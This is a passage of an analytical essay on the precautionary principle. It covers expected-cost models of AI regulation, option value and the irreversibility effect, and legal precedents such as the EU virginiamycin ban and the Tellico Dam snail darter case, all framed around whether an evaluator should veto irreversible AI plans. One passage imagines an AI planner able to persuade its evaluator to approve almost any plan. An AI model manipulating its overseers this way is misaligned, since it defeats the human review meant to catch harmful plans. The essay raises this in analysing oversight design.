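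Gardiner's fourth condition is meant to exclude stories of this kind, and Taleb and colleagues likewise speak of "genuine" risks. Phillips-Robins objects that nobody can say which threats are realistic without using probabilities, and that anyone who has probabilities might as well do a full cost-benefit analysis. The bioethicist David Resnik, who defends reasonable measures against plausible and serious threats, separates plausibility from probability. He judges a threat's plausibility by the scientific arguments for it, such as whether it fits with what is already known and whether anything like it has happened before, and he allows that a plausible threat may be extremely unlikely.

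Resnik's distinction may be less clean than he hopes, since precedent is also evidence of probability. But Phillips-Robins's conclusion still doesn't follow. A geologist may be able to say that an eruption this century is a real possibility without knowing whether the chance is 2 per cent or 40. That is enough to distinguish the volcano from the farmer's daughter, but not enough for a cost-benefit analysis. Similarly, an evaluator could demand a mechanism and some supporting evidence for every catastrophe blamed on a plan, and would have to demand the same for every catastrophe blamed on refusing it.

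### What each mistake would cost

How much evidence a regulator needs should depend on how serious a mistake would be. In 2025 the economist Kim Kaivanto based a model of AI governance on this idea, using signal detection theory, a method for deciding whether a noisy reading shows something real.

Suppose a regulator thinks at first that an AI product has a probability *p* of being harmful. Then some test results arrive. Their *likelihood ratio*, *L*, is how many times more probable those results would be if the product were harmful than if it were safe. The regulator can make two mistakes, restricting a safe product (a false alarm) or allowing a harmful one (a miss). To keep the expected cost of mistakes as low as possible, the regulator should restrict the product when

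*L* > ((1 − *p*)/*p*) × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss)

Each cost is the amount by which the mistake is worse than the correct decision would have been. The threshold for *L* varies enormously:

| Probability of harm before the test | Both mistakes cost the same | A miss costs 1,000 times as much |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 999 | 1 |
| 1% | 99 | 0.1 |
| 10% | 9 | 0.009 |

If the probability of harm before seeing the results is 1 per cent, and allowing a harmful product is as bad as restricting a safe one, the regulator should restrict the product only if the results are at least 99 times as likely from a harmful product as from a safe one. If allowing a harmful product is 1,000 times as bad as restricting a safe one, the threshold falls to about 0.1. The regulator should then restrict the product even if the results favour safety, unless they are more than about ten times as likely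 from a safe product as from a harmful one.

With better tests, a regulator this cautious restricts fewer safe products. Suppose harmful products score higher than safe ones on average, and both sets of scores follow bell curves of the same width. With the threshold of 0.1, the regulator restricts about 97 per cent of safe products if the averages are one standard deviation apart, and 23 per cent if they are three apart. In both cases it catches at least 98 per cent of the harmful ones.

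When missing a real hazard would be very harmful and the test is poor, almost any result would lead to a restriction, so there is no point in waiting for it. Kaivanto interprets the Rio Declaration as saying that officials should not postpone protection when no realistic result would change their minds. Under the same formula, it can be best to approve a product at once if false alarms are harmful enough. Kaivanto identifies this with the "innovation principle" that some European companies have promoted as a counterweight to precaution. In cases between these two, the regulator should watch and wait.

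Kaivanto's model can also account for Sunstein's point that precautions do harm. When countries phased out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, some of the substitutes proved toxic to laboratory animals and also warmed the climate. Such side effects reduce the benefit of a correct restriction and increase the harm of a mistaken one, and both changes raise the threshold. A regulator therefore has to specify the restriction before working out whether it is justified. The strongest forms of precaution amount to assigning infinite harm to a miss, which lowers the threshold to zero, so that no evidence of safety could be enough.

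Kaivanto more or less accepts the criticism that the precautionary principle is redundant. Scientists conventionally limit false alarms to a fixed rate, often 5 per cent, however serious the consequences of missing a real danger. On Kaivanto's view, the principle corrects for that habit, and nobody would need it if scientists and officials all reasoned with probabilities and costs.

However, the model depends on costs and probabilities that Kaivanto concedes rival interest groups will contest. Trials of limited size and length can help, because they cap the cost of a miss while the regulator learns more. But Kaivanto doubts that the model can justify such trials for general-purpose AI systems, which have so many possible uses that nobody could list everything that might go wrong.

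McClelland (2026), in *How to Navigate Uncertainty About AI Consciousness*, raises a related problem about whether to protect AI systems that might be able to suffer. A common proposal is to take precautions once the probability that a system can suffer passes some threshold. McClelland argues that any estimate would have a large margin of error, because nobody agrees on what counts as a sign of consciousness or on whether the signs used for animals apply to machines. We cannot apply the rule with confidence if we cannot tell which side of the threshold a system falls on.

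The objection also applies to Kaivanto's model. Suppose a miss is 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm and the probability of harm is between 0.01 and 10 per cent. The threshold is then about 10 at the lowest probability and 0.009 at the highest. If the test results are neutral, with a likelihood ratio of 1, the regulator should allow the product at the lowest probability and restrict it at the highest. The model gives no clear answer in many of the cases where people most want one, but some decisions don't depend on which probability in the range is right. If a miss is a million times as bad as a false alarm, for example, the threshold is at most 0.01, and neutral results lead to a restriction across the whole range.

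McClelland's remedy is to ask the easier question of whether a system has states that would feel good or bad if it were conscious. A system without such states cannot suffer, and researchers may be able to rule them out without solving the problem of consciousness. Asking whether a plan is reversible, instead of whether it is good, also replaces a hard question with an easier one, but it gives less assurance because a reversible plan can still do terrible harm before anyone reverses it.

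Someone using Kaivanto's model to judge an irreversible plan would treat irreversibility as increasing the loss from approving a harmful plan, possibly by a great deal, rather than as a separate test. They would still need to estimate the probability of harm and the loss from refusing a good plan. The loss from refusal can reverse the decision. Suppose a plan has a 1 per cent chance of causing a permanent loss of 1,000 units. If another plan is almost as good, wrongly refusing this one might lose only 1, and the evaluator should refuse unless the evidence favours safety by more than ten to one. If refusal would leave people exposed to a danger that causes a loss of 500, the evaluator should approve the plan unless the evidence favours harm by more than about 50 to one.

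## When is it worth paying to keep options open?

Every loss is irreversible in one sense, because time runs only one way. Sunstein (2008), in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, gives the example of someone who plays tennis one afternoon instead of working and can never have that afternoon back. Delaying an Alaskan oil project for five years is also irreversible in this sense, because nobody can go back and use the oil during those years. If "irreversible" meant only this, a veto on irreversible plans would block every plan, and every refusal would be irreversible too.

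### Lost flexibility and irreplaceable things

People who worry about irreversible damage might simply mean damage that is both lasting and large. Losing a wisdom tooth is permanent but trivial. Two hundred deaths from air pollution are worse than 200 illnesses, partly because death is permanent. Sunstein accepts that permanence makes a harm more serious, but on this reading a rule about irreversible harm is only part of a rule about serious harm. An evaluator who already counts how long each effect will last would not need a separate test for irreversibility.

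In economics, an irreversible choice is a problem because it reduces flexibility. People who aren't sure they want another child, for example, may still do a great deal to keep the possibility open. The value of keeping a choice open is called its *option value*, and AI researchers have since tried to measure the options that an agent's actions close off.

The second meaning comes from environmental ethics and concerns things that have no substitute. Someone who mourns an extinct species does not think of it as a financial loss. An artificial watercourse would not replace a wild river for someone who cared about the river's origins and history. Philosophers call such goods *incommensurable* with money.

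Incommensurable goods are not infinitely valuable. Parents take some precautions to protect their children and decide against others, without regarding their children as equivalent to money. Sunstein admits that no particular policy follows from this second meaning, only that officials should notice what kind of thing they are giving up. Precautions can also destroy irreplaceable things, as when a dam built to replace a coal plant floods a unique valley. Anyone justifying a veto on these grounds would have to give irreplaceable things lexical priority and accept the difficulties that follow.

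Sunstein bases his Irreversible Harm Precautionary Principle on the value of flexibility. Under this principle, when regulators face an irreversible loss and do not know its size, likelihood or timing, they should be willing to pay something now to keep the ability to prevent it later. How much they should pay depends on the case. The judge Richard Posner applied this reasoning to climate change. Greenhouse gases stay in the atmosphere so long that even modest cuts now give regulators a chance to slow or stop warming later at a lower cost. Regulators who follow the principle should decline to pay for flexibility if it costs too much, whereas a veto applies regardless of cost.

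### What waiting is worth

The economics behind the principle goes back to two papers of 1974. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, Arrow and Fisher considered a virgin redwood forest that the authorities could keep for recreation or open to loggers. They can change their minds next year only if they keep it. When they expect to learn more about what the forest is worth, the benefits of clearing it now should be "adjusted to reflect the loss of options it entails". In the other paper, the French economist Claude Henry reached a similar result, which he called the irreversibility effect.

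An invented AI plan shows how this works. Running the plan now brings a benefit of 40 at once. Later it turns out to be either benign, which brings another 100, or harmful, which loses 120, and nobody can undo it in either case. The probability that it is benign is 0.6. The evaluator can run the plan now, refuse it for good, or wait, which forfeits the immediate 40. On average these choices are worth:

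- Run the plan now: 40 + (0.6 × 100) − (0.4 × 120) = 52
- Wait, learn the truth, and run the plan only if it is benign: 0.6 × 100 = 60
- Wait, learn nothing, and run the plan anyway: (0.6 × 100) − (0.4 × 120) = 12
- Refuse the plan for good: 0

*What's the Option?* (Traeger 2013) defines *quasi-option value* as the value of waiting with learning minus the value of waiting without it. Here it is 60 − 12 = 48. Waiting is the best choice because this is more than the 40 that waiting gives up. The calculation uses plain averages, so the evaluator doesn't have to dislike risk to prefer waiting.

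The terminology is confusing, because other economists would give a figure of 8 for the same plan. Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck, who studied business investment, asked how much someone gains from being able to postpone a decision and learn, which here is 60 − 52 = 8. The OECD's *Quasi-option value* also prefers a definition that gives 8. The 48 is what learning is worth to someone who is already going to wait, and the 8 is what someone gains by waiting instead of running the plan at once.

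The smaller figure is the one that matters if delay itself causes losses, because running the plan now is better once those losses exceed 8. For example, if the opportunity has more than about a 13 per cent chance of vanishing during the wait, the average value of waiting falls below 52.

Permanently refusing the plan is the worst of the sensible choices, worse than even running it without learning more first. Quasi-option value depends on the evaluator being free to approve the plan after learning that it is benign. A strict veto on irreversible plans removes that freedom, because a benign plan is still irreversible. The economics of option value therefore supports delaying approval where the evidence is likely to improve, but not refusing permanently.

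It also doesn't support an extra penalty on irreversible plans if the evaluator has already compared running them now with running them later. Quasi-option value is the gain from making decisions in a sensible order, and the OECD stresses that it is not a further benefit of a forest to add to its timber and wildlife. An evaluator who calculates that waiting is worth 60 and then adds a premium for flexibility has counted the same gain twice.

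### An evaluator who cannot learn

All this assumes that the evaluator finds out the truth. Suppose instead that its later verdict is right with probability *q*, whether the plan is benign or harmful. Waiting and then following the verdict is worth

60*q* − 48(1 − *q*) = 108*q* − 48

which exceeds 52 only when *q* is above about 0.93.

| Chance that the verdict is right | Value of waiting | Quasi-option value | Better choice |
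|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 12 | 0 | Run now |
| 70% | 27.6 | 15.6 | Run now |
| 90% | 49.2 | 37.2 | Run now |
| 95% | 54.6 | 42.6 | Wait |
| 100% | 60 | 48 | Wait |

At 50 per cent accuracy, the verdict is no better than a coin toss, so after waiting the evaluator should ignore it and run the plan, which is then worth 12. At 90 per cent, the evaluator learns a great deal, but not enough to make up for the 40 lost by waiting. An evaluator who never rejected a benign plan would have to catch more than five in six harmful ones for waiting to be worthwhile.

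Such accuracy may be impossible for a superhuman plan. If people will understand the plan no better in a year than they do today, waiting a year gives up the early benefits and gains nothing. Option value is therefore lowest when people cannot judge the plan, even though that is what makes a veto attractive.

An evaluator that can't learn should still refuse some plans. If the possible loss is 1,200 instead of 120, running the plan now loses 380 on average. Waiting for a verdict helps only if the verdict is right more than 89 per cent of the time. An evaluator that is right 85 per cent of the time would lose 21 on average by acting on its own approvals, so it should refuse the plan whatever it concludes. Refusal is correct here because the possible loss is so large, not because refusing keeps an option open.

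Sometimes people can learn a lot by trying something and nothing by waiting, as Holm and Harris complained about genetically modified plants. In the original example, suppose the evaluator can run a tenth of the plan, with a tenth of the benefits and harms, and that this trial reveals whether the plan is benign. The trial is worth 5.2 on average (a tenth of 52). Running the other nine-tenths only if the plan is benign adds 0.6 × 90 = 54. The total of 59.2 is almost as good as waiting and learning the truth for free. A strict veto would block the trial too, because nobody could undo a tenth of the plan either. But a trial of something that spreads by itself, such as a virus, might not stay at a tenth.

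### Irreversibility on both sides

Protection also uses up options. A company that installs equipment to reduce pollution usually can't get its money back if the pollution turns out to be harmless. Pindyck (2006), in *Uncertainty in Environmental Economics*, describes two kinds of irreversibility that "work in opposite directions". The money spent on a policy is a sunk cost, which is a reason to wait for better information. Preventing permanent damage is a sunk benefit, which is a reason to adopt the policy early. Ignoring the sunk cost biases a cost-benefit analysis towards the policy, and ignoring the sunk benefit biases it against the policy.

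Suppose a factory has a 30 per cent chance of poisoning a lake, and scientists will know for certain in a year. A filter costs $10 million and has no resale value. If the company waits, it will buy the filter only if the discharge proves harmful, but in that case the lake will already have suffered permanent damage worth *D* million dollars. The average cost of waiting is 0.3 × (10 + *D*), so waiting is cheaper than fitting the filter now as long as *D* is below about 23. If the company could resell the filter for $9 million when the discharge proved harmless, fitting it now would cost only $3.7 million on average, and waiting would be cheaper only if *D* was below about 2.3. The damage needed to justify acting at once falls by a factor of ten when most of the filter's cost is recoverable, even though the risk to the lake is the same.

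Climate policy has both problems on a much larger scale. Kolstad (1996), in *Fundamental irreversibilities in stock externalities*, analyses the tension between emitting less today, in case the damage is permanent, and investing less in pollution control, in case the equipment proves useless. Sims and Finnoff (2014), in *Opposing Irreversibilities in Environmental Policy*, find that when both kinds of irreversibility are present, there are two thresholds to watch, one environmental and one economic. Sunstein points out that nuclear power, which China has defended as a way to limit warming, might itself cause irreversible harm.

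In the 1990s, the economists Alistair Ulph and David Ulph argued that the irreversibility of warming might not require lower emissions now. In their model, warming is irreversible because people can stop emitting greenhouse gases but cannot emit less than none. This limit affects what people should do today only if bad news might later make them want to go below zero, rather than just cut their emissions. The same reasoning applies to plans of any kind, since closing off an option does no harm if nobody would ever want to use it, whatever they learned. An evaluator that only counted the options a plan removed would miss this.

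There isn't much evidence about how large these effects are, and not all of it favours protection. The OECD describes a study of Costa Rican forests by Bulte and colleagues, in which uncertainty justified conserving more forest than certainty would have. But uncertainty mattered considerably less than ordinary questions of valuation, such as how to count the forests' benefits to the rest of the world. In a survey about cleaning up Clear Lake in Iowa, Corrigan and colleagues asked how much compensation people would want for committing to the improvement immediately instead of deciding after another year of learning. They wanted more than 75 per cent of what they were willing to pay for the improvement itself. The survey had only 158 responses, but people in it clearly put a high value on keeping the option *not* to protect the environment.

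Refusing an AI plan can close options in the same way. Suppose the plan in the example would also end a danger that has a 10 per cent chance of causing a loss of 100 while the evaluator waits. Waiting then adds an average loss of 10, which is more than the 8 it gained, so the evaluator should run the plan now, even if it is irreversible. The dispute over delaying advanced AI has much the same structure.

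Sunstein adds two reasons to be careful about paying to keep options open. Later generations will probably be richer and know more, so it may be unfair to make people today pay heavily for problems their descendants could handle more easily. That argument fails if waiting leaves the descendants with a problem they can't solve at all. The people who pay may also be those who can least afford it. India and China, for example, might suffer more than richer countries from strict limits on emissions, although poor countries also stand to gain most from a stable climate.

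### Does the prospect of learning call for more restraint?

The 1974 results are clearest for all-or-nothing choices, such as whether to clear a forest. But people can often choose how much to do, and then the prospect of learning more may justify either more or less restraint today. The economists Christian Gollier, Bruno Jullien and Nicolas Treich worked out conditions for this in 2000. Godard (2026), in *On the Precautionary Principle*, traces the model they used to the theory of saving.

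The people of an imaginary village have 100 sacks of grain. They eat some this year and plant the rest. One crop returns two sacks for every sack planted if the year is wet and nothing if it is dry, and another crop does the opposite. Wet and dry years are equally likely. Without a forecast, the villagers plant equal amounts of both crops and get back as much as they planted. With a reliable forecast, they plant only the right crop and get back twice as much. They must decide how much to eat before the forecast arrives, but they know whether one is coming.

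Let the benefit of eating *c* sacks in a year be *u*(*c*) = *c*^(1 − γ)/(1 − γ), or the logarithm of *c* when γ is 1. The number γ measures aversion to risk. To do as well as possible over the two years, the villagers should save this much:

| γ | Sacks saved if no forecast is coming | Sacks saved if a forecast is coming |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50 | 67 |
| 1 | 50 | 50 |
| 2 | 50 | 41 |

The forecast makes each sack saved more useful, which is a reason to save more, but it also makes the villagers better off next year, which is a reason to save less. The first effect is stronger when γ is below 1, and the second when γ is above 1. If saving grain stands for holding back on a dangerous activity, the prospect of better science justifies more restraint when γ is below 1 and less when it is above 1.

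Gollier, Jullien and Treich stated a more general condition in terms of *prudence*, the tendency to save more when the future is uncertain. For small risks, or risks with two possible outcomes, the prospect of learning justifies more restraint now if

−*u*‴/*u*″ > 2 × (−*u*″/*u*′)

where the left side measures absolute prudence and the bracket on the right measures absolute risk aversion. In words, prudence must be more than twice as large as risk aversion. For the villagers, the condition becomes (γ + 1)/*c* > 2γ/*c*, which is true only when γ is below 1. Economists commonly assume that γ is 1 or more, so the condition is quite demanding.

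Gollier and his co-authors also argued that the prospect of learning does not justify more restraint when the condition fails. Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2002), in *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect*, object that this argument relies on a theorem Larry Epstein proved in 1980. The theorem shows that restraint should increase if the condition is met, but does not establish whether it should if the condition isn't met. They conclude that the irreversibility effect holds more widely than economists had thought, and that the exceptions are probably unimportant in practice.

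They seem right about the logic, but the village is a simple case in which the effect fails. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* accepts a failure of this kind when people are very reluctant to shift consumption from one period to another. According to the paper, the effect holds if information is worth more to people who have kept more freedom to act on it. It is useful to ask whether an AI plan meets this condition. If the evaluator expects to learn something in a year that would matter only if the plan had not yet gone ahead, there is reason to wait. If what it learns would help people live with the plan's effects equally well whether they had gone ahead fully or in part, the prospect of learning gives no special reason to hold back.

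### Uncertainty that may never be resolved

Claude Henry later came to think that learning was not the core of the precautionary principle. In *Formalization and Applications of the Precautionary Principle*, Henry and Henry (2026) present a model from their 2002 working paper. They point out that the classic statements of the principle mention a lack of scientific certainty without implying that it will ever be resolved. The models of 1974 and 2000 assume that decision-makers can give each outcome a single probability, whereas the Henrys' model allows that science may supply only a range of probabilities.

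The Henrys call an action *unambiguous* if science gives definite probabilities for all its consequences. A "non-precautionary" planner considers only unambiguous actions and chooses the best. They prove that this is a mistake for a wide class of preferences. One of their examples is a local authority that hears uncertain reports of a health hazard in a school's building material. Suppose that replacing the material costs $1 million and would prevent $100 million of harm, and that scientists put the probability of that harm between 2 and 20 per cent. Replacement is worth at least $2 million on average, but an authority that ignored every action without a definite probability would leave the material in place.

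The result implies that a decision-maker must consider ambiguous actions, but not that they must choose the most cautious action. It is also an argument against an automatic veto, because an evaluator who refused every plan whose effects had no definite probability would be ignoring ambiguous actions, like the authority with the school, and so might miss the best option.

Tallon (2026), in *Discussion of "Formalization and Applications of the Precautionary Principle"*, praises the Henrys for defining scientific knowledge independently of what the decision-maker wants. He suggests extensions, including consistency over time and ways to establish the ranges of probability in practice. Both matter for AI plans, because an evaluator would face ranges of probability and hope to narrow them by waiting. The evaluator would therefore need to handle both learning, as the older models do, and ambiguity,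 as the Henrys' model does.

Godard warns of a danger in acting too early on such uncertainty. The sooner officials consider a possible hazard, the more severe it can appear and the stricter their response becomes, even though the hazard itself has not changed. Someone judging AI plans could make the same error, because a new plan has more unexplored ways to go wrong than one that people have studied for a year. Temporary restrictions are a partial remedy, provided that somebody reviews them.

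### Tying one's own hands

Flexibility is not always worth having. Ulysses had his sailors tie him to the mast because he expected to make a bad decision when he heard the Sirens. Sunstein calls the benefit of removing one's own options *precommitment value*, and suggests that regulators might want it to protect against short-sightedness, biased judgement or pressure from interest groups.

*Institutional Design for Environmental Acts* (Guillouet and Martimort, 2026) formalizes this argument. In its model, each action brings some benefit, but once the running total of actions passes an unknown tipping point, the risk of an irreversible catastrophe rises. Decision-makers can see the total but have biased beliefs about the danger, and nobody can write a constitution that covers every situation in advance. Limiting what decision-makers may do early on can then leave everyone better off. Guillouet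 and Martimort regard the precautionary principle as a second-best institution of this kind, one that would be unnecessary if decision-makers had sound beliefs.

This is a more promising argument for restricting AI plans than option value, because it doesn't depend on the evaluator learning anything. If a planner can persuade its evaluator to approve almost any plan, relying on the evaluator's judgement is dangerous, and a rule fixed beforehand at least limits how much can go wrong. But the rule in the model only caps early actions, so some still go ahead. A total ban would be right only if even the first few actions did more harm than good on average.

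## How have laws tried to forbid irreversible damage?

Legislators and courts have been fixing rules beforehand for more than fifty years. Some of their rules only make officials write down what they are about to destroy, while others forbid the destruction outright. The rules differ in who decides, what evidence counts and how a project can still go ahead:

| Device | Who decides | On what evidence | Way out |
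|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure (US environmental statements) | The agency that wants the project | Its own study of the effects | Publish the study and proceed |
| Temporary halt (injunctions) | A judge | Often an early look at the facts | The halt ends with the case, or once the defect is put right |
| Conditional precaution (EU) | Political institutions | A scientific assessment, which may be incomplete | Review as the science develops |
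| Prohibition on paper (World Charter for Nature) | Each government | Likely irreversible damage | None stated |
| Enforceable prohibition (US Endangered Species Act) | A minister lists the species and courts enforce the ban | Whether the project threatens a listed species | An exemption committee or a new law |

### Listing what will be lost

Under the National Environmental Policy Act of 1969 (NEPA), an American federal agency planning a major project must first publish a statement of the project's environmental effects. The statement must list any "irreversible and irretrievable" commitments of resources, such as a valley that the agency means to flood, but the agency doesn't have to avoid them. In *TVA v. Hill* (1978), the U.S. Supreme Court described NEPA as essentially procedural, because agencies must investigate a project's effects but may then weigh them against its benefits.

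The dam in that case had already been challenged under NEPA. In 1967 the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federal corporation, began building the Tellico Dam on the Little Tennessee River. The reservoir would cover 16,500 acres, including good farmland and the sites of Cherokee towns, one of them the former Cherokee capital. Local citizens and conservation groups sued, and a judge found that TVA had violated NEPA. He stopped the work for 21 months, until late 1973, when he accepted TVA's final environmental impact statement and TVA resumed building.

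Disclosure helps prevent damage that an agency would cause out of ignorance, but it does much less to stop an agency that knows what it is destroying and overrates the benefits, because the agency is judging its own project. TVA may have been such an agency, since officials who examined the dam in 1979 concluded that it wasn't worth finishing. An unnecessary disclosure does little harm, since it takes only time and paperwork. But disclosure has to come early to be useful. The Supreme Court accepted that it would make sense to stop applying NEPA to a project once the agency no longer has a meaningful chance to weigh the benefits against the damage.

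### A halt while the court decides

The NEPA lawsuit stopped work at Tellico only because the judge issued an injunction, a court order to stop. Judges can also issue one before hearing the full case if the harm would otherwise happen in the meantime. They don't have to stop every breach of the law, and they usually compare what each side would suffer.

The irreparable harm in these cases can also be harm to a company. In 1999 the drug company Pfizer asked a European Union court to suspend a ban on virginiamycin, an antibiotic that farmers fed to animals to make them grow faster. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Orders of the President of the Court of First Instance* (1999), the court's president would suspend the ban only if it might destroy the company or permanently damage its market share. He found that it would do neither, because Pfizer could still sell the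 drug outside the EU and had not shown that its Belgian factory would close.

He then weighed Pfizer's losses against the danger to public health. Bacteria in animals might become resistant to the antibiotic and pass that resistance to bacteria in people, leaving doctors with fewer drugs that worked. He ruled that health took precedence and left the ban in place until the full trial.

A judge in this position has to ask which mistake a later judgment could repair. If Pfizer won at trial, it could go back to selling the drug in Europe, but no judgment could make resistant bacteria treatable again. The president looked for permanent losses on both sides, which Sunstein complains that strong precaution fails to do. His order was also easy to revise because it left the final case undecided. But injunctions have weaknesses, since somebody has to sue in time and a judge may have to decide before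 anyone has tested the evidence.

### Precaution under conditions

The EU had banned virginiamycin under the precautionary principle. Its treaty mentions the principle only once, in the part on the environment, and does not define it, so the European Commission, the EU's executive, issued guidance. Its *Communication from the Commission on the precautionary principle* (2000) allows officials to invoke the principle when somebody has identified a possible harm, scientists have evaluated it as fully as they can, and the risk is still too uncertain to determine. Scientists consider whether the damage could be reversed, along with its extent, its persistence and how long it would take to appear, but irreversibility alone is not enough to invoke the principle.

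What to do next is a political decision. Officials may ban a product, but they may also pay for research, warn the public or do nothing. Any measure they take should meet several conditions:

- *Proportionality.* The measure should fit the level of protection that society has chosen, and it must not aim at zero risk. Officials should look for milder measures that protect people equally well, though sometimes a total ban is the only possible response.
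- *Consistency.* The measure should resemble those already in place for similar risks that scientists understand better. (Steel's condition of the same name is a different test, of whether a principle condemns its own remedy.)
- *Costs and benefits.* Officials should compare acting with not acting, in the short and the long term. The comparison includes what the public will accept as well as money, and health counts for more than economic considerations.
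- *Review.* Officials should re-examine the measure as the science develops.

There is also a condition of non-discrimination, meant to stop governments using precaution to shut out foreign goods.

Review is a limited safeguard because a measure can stay in force for as long as the data are inadequate and the risk seems too high. A "provisional" ban may therefore last indefinitely if nobody does the research. The Commission addresses this by making somebody responsible for producing the evidence. According to EUR-Lex's official summary, *The precautionary principle*, consumers normally have to show that a product is dangerous, except for medicines, pesticides and food additives. When officials take a precautionary measure, they may instead require the producer to prove that the product is not dangerous, but they have to decide this case by case.

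The Commission's guidance changed no law, but the EU's Court of First Instance adopted much of it when it decided Pfizer's full case in September 2002. The dispute began when Denmark banned the antibiotic virginiamycin after its veterinary laboratory warned about resistance. The EU's scientific committee on animal nutrition disagreed. Segnana (2002) recounts in *The Precautionary Principle* that the committee found no immediate risk to public health in Denmark and said a full assessment would need figures on how much resistance passed from livestock to people. Denmark then submitted an experiment on live rats, and the committee replied that it contained nothing new. In December 1998 the Council, which represents the member governments, banned the drug anyway, along with three other antibiotics.

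Pfizer accused the EU of trying to eliminate all risk. The court agreed that zero risk was not a legitimate standard, and that officials could not take a "purely hypothetical approach to the risk, founded on mere conjecture". Officials did not need conclusive proof, but they did need as thorough a scientific assessment as the circumstances allowed, with enough evidence to suggest a real risk. The court found that three scientific studies provided that evidence, and upheld the ban.

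Irreversibility helped the Council's case. The judges called resistance "a virtually irreversible phenomenon" and let the Council protect a family of antibiotics that Danish doctors were not yet using on people. Pfizer argued that new antibiotics could treat any resistant infections, but the judges replied that it was important for doctors to have several to choose from. Their reply resembles the economists' argument for keeping options open, though nobody in the case had to calculate what the option was worth.

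The court's test rules out acting on baseless fears but leaves political institutions wide discretion. Its judges would intervene only if the Council had made a manifest error, and the Council could overrule its own experts if it gave reasons of comparable scientific quality. In a companion case on bacitracin zinc, another of the four drugs, the Council had not asked the committee for an opinion. Existing knowledge about related antibiotics was enough, according to the court's press release, reproduced in Times Higher Education's *Applying precautionary principle to veterinary pharmaceuticals, CFI upholds ban on antibiotic additives* (2002).

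Segnana thinks the court was right, because scientists have no democratic mandate to decide how much risk a society should accept. That is a good reason to let ministers choose the level of risk, but a weaker one for letting them choose between conflicting interpretations of the evidence, and the two choices are hard to separate in practice. The duty to give scientific reasons is therefore the main protection against ministers imposing a ban for some other purpose.

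The Council had called the ban an interim measure and was due to re-examine it by the end of 2000. The ban was still in place when the court ruled more than a year and a half later.

### A prohibition without force

The World Charter for Nature, which the United Nations General Assembly adopted in 1982, has the strictest wording in international texts and is among the oldest of them. Under the Charter, activities likely to cause irreversible damage to nature "shall be avoided". If an activity poses a significant risk of other damage, its proponents must show that the expected benefits outweigh the potential damage. Benefits can therefore justify a serious risk but not a likely irreversible loss, which is almost exactly the distinction that an irreversibility veto makes.

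The Charter is a non-binding General Assembly resolution, so no court could enforce it against a state. It provides no test for deciding what counts as irreversible and no procedure for exceptions. Because governments didn't have to obey the rule, they never had to find out whether they could follow it in practice. The European Commission credits the Charter with the first international recognition of the precautionary principle, which later treaties took up. But when governments met at Rio ten years later, they settled for milder language about cost-effective measures.

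### The snail darter and the dam

Congress had already passed a prohibition that courts could enforce. Section 7 of the Endangered Species Act of 1973 requires federal agencies to "insure" that nothing they authorise, fund or carry out jeopardises an endangered species or destroys its critical habitat. An earlier law had told agencies to protect habitat only "insofar as is practicable" and consistent with their main purposes, but Congress left those qualifications out of the 1973 Act.

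Four months before the Endangered Species Act passed, a University of Tennessee fish specialist named David Etnier found a previously unknown fish in the stretch of river that the Tellico Dam would flood. The snail darter was three inches long and ate snails, which need clean gravel in fast, cool water. As far as anyone knew, it lived nowhere else. The Secretary of the Interior listed it as endangered in 1975 and declared that part of the river its critical habitat in 1976. TVA moved some of the fish to the nearby Hiwassee River, but the Secretary thought TVA had not studied whether they could survive there.

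Conservationists sued again in 1976, when the dam was about 80 per cent complete. The trial judge agreed that closing the dam would probably endanger the species' survival, but he refused to stop the project. He calculated that stopping it would waste $53 million of the $78 million already spent. He applied NEPA's phrase for lost nature, "irreversible and irretrievable commitment of resources", to this money. The case therefore involved both of Pindyck's kinds of irreversibility, environmental damage and sunk spending.

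In economic terms, the judge was wrong to treat the $53 million as a reason to finish the dam, because TVA could not get it back either way. The relevant question was whether the benefits of a working dam exceeded the remaining cost and the loss of the river. The judge had also refused an early injunction, and TVA kept spending while the case went on. By the time the Supreme Court ruled, total spending had passed $110 million.

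An appeals court overruled the trial judge in January 1977 and ordered a permanent halt to the dam. The halt would end only if Congress exempted the dam, or if the Secretary took the fish off the list or redrew its critical habitat. New evidence about the fish could therefore lift the ban, but evidence about the dam's value could do so only by persuading Congress.

The Supreme Court upheld the halt in 1978 by six votes to three. Chief Justice Warren Burger wrote that Congress had meant to reverse the trend towards extinction, "whatever the cost", and had regarded the value of endangered species as "incalculable". Courts therefore had no authority to weigh the fish against $100 million. In effect, the Court read the Act as putting species ahead of any amount of money.

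Congress's stated reasons for the Act were more modest. A House committee pointed out that scientists had learned to make a chemical important in regulating human ovulation after finding it in a common plant. If the plant had died out first, nobody would have tried to make the chemical. Other species might hold "answers to questions which we have not yet learned to ask". This is an argument from option value, which can be large but is not infinite. The priority became absolute because Congress had removed the qualifying words, and the judges did not think it was their job to restore them.

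Justice Lewis Powell, dissenting, called the result absurd. He wrote that under the majority's reading, a newly discovered water spider or amoeba could shut down any federal project. The conservationists' lawyer, Zygmunt Plater, had conceded at the hearing that the Act would apply even to the Grand Coulee Dam, which had been running for decades, if an endangered species turned up there. Justice William Rehnquist thought the trial judge should have kept the usual freedom to refuse an injunction. The majority answered that it was Congress's job to set priorities. Powell predicted that Congress would soon amend the Act.

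### An exemption refused, then granted

Congress did so within months by creating the Endangered Species Committee, which can let a project proceed even if a species may die out as a result. The committee soon became known as the "God Squad". According to National Parks Traveler's *The God Squad*, it has seven votes. Three belong to the secretaries of the Interior, Agriculture and the Army, two to the heads of the federal environmental and oceanic agencies, one to the chair of the White House Council of Economic Advisers, and one to the affected states.

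An exemption ordinarily requires at least five committee members to agree that there is no reasonable alternative, that the project is of regional or national significance, and that its benefits clearly outweigh those of any course that would spare the species. Congress also addressed the problem of sunk costs by barring an agency, while it is consulting about a threatened species, from making any "irreversible or irretrievable" commitment of resources that would rule out reasonable alternatives. NEPA had required agencies only to list such commitments, but now they had to postpone some of them.

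The committee took up Tellico in January 1979 and unanimously refused an exemption. Charles Schultze, the economist who chaired the Council of Economic Advisers, observed that the dam was about 95 per cent complete and that its benefits still didn't justify the cost of finishing it. Plater was still citing that verdict decades later, in an interview with Montana Public Radio. On the committee's figures, the dam was a bad investment even without putting a price on the fish, although Tellico is famous as a case of a valuable dam sacrificed for a small fish. The veto was useful mainly because it forced an independent review of a project that had already gone through an environmental statement and years of funding votes.

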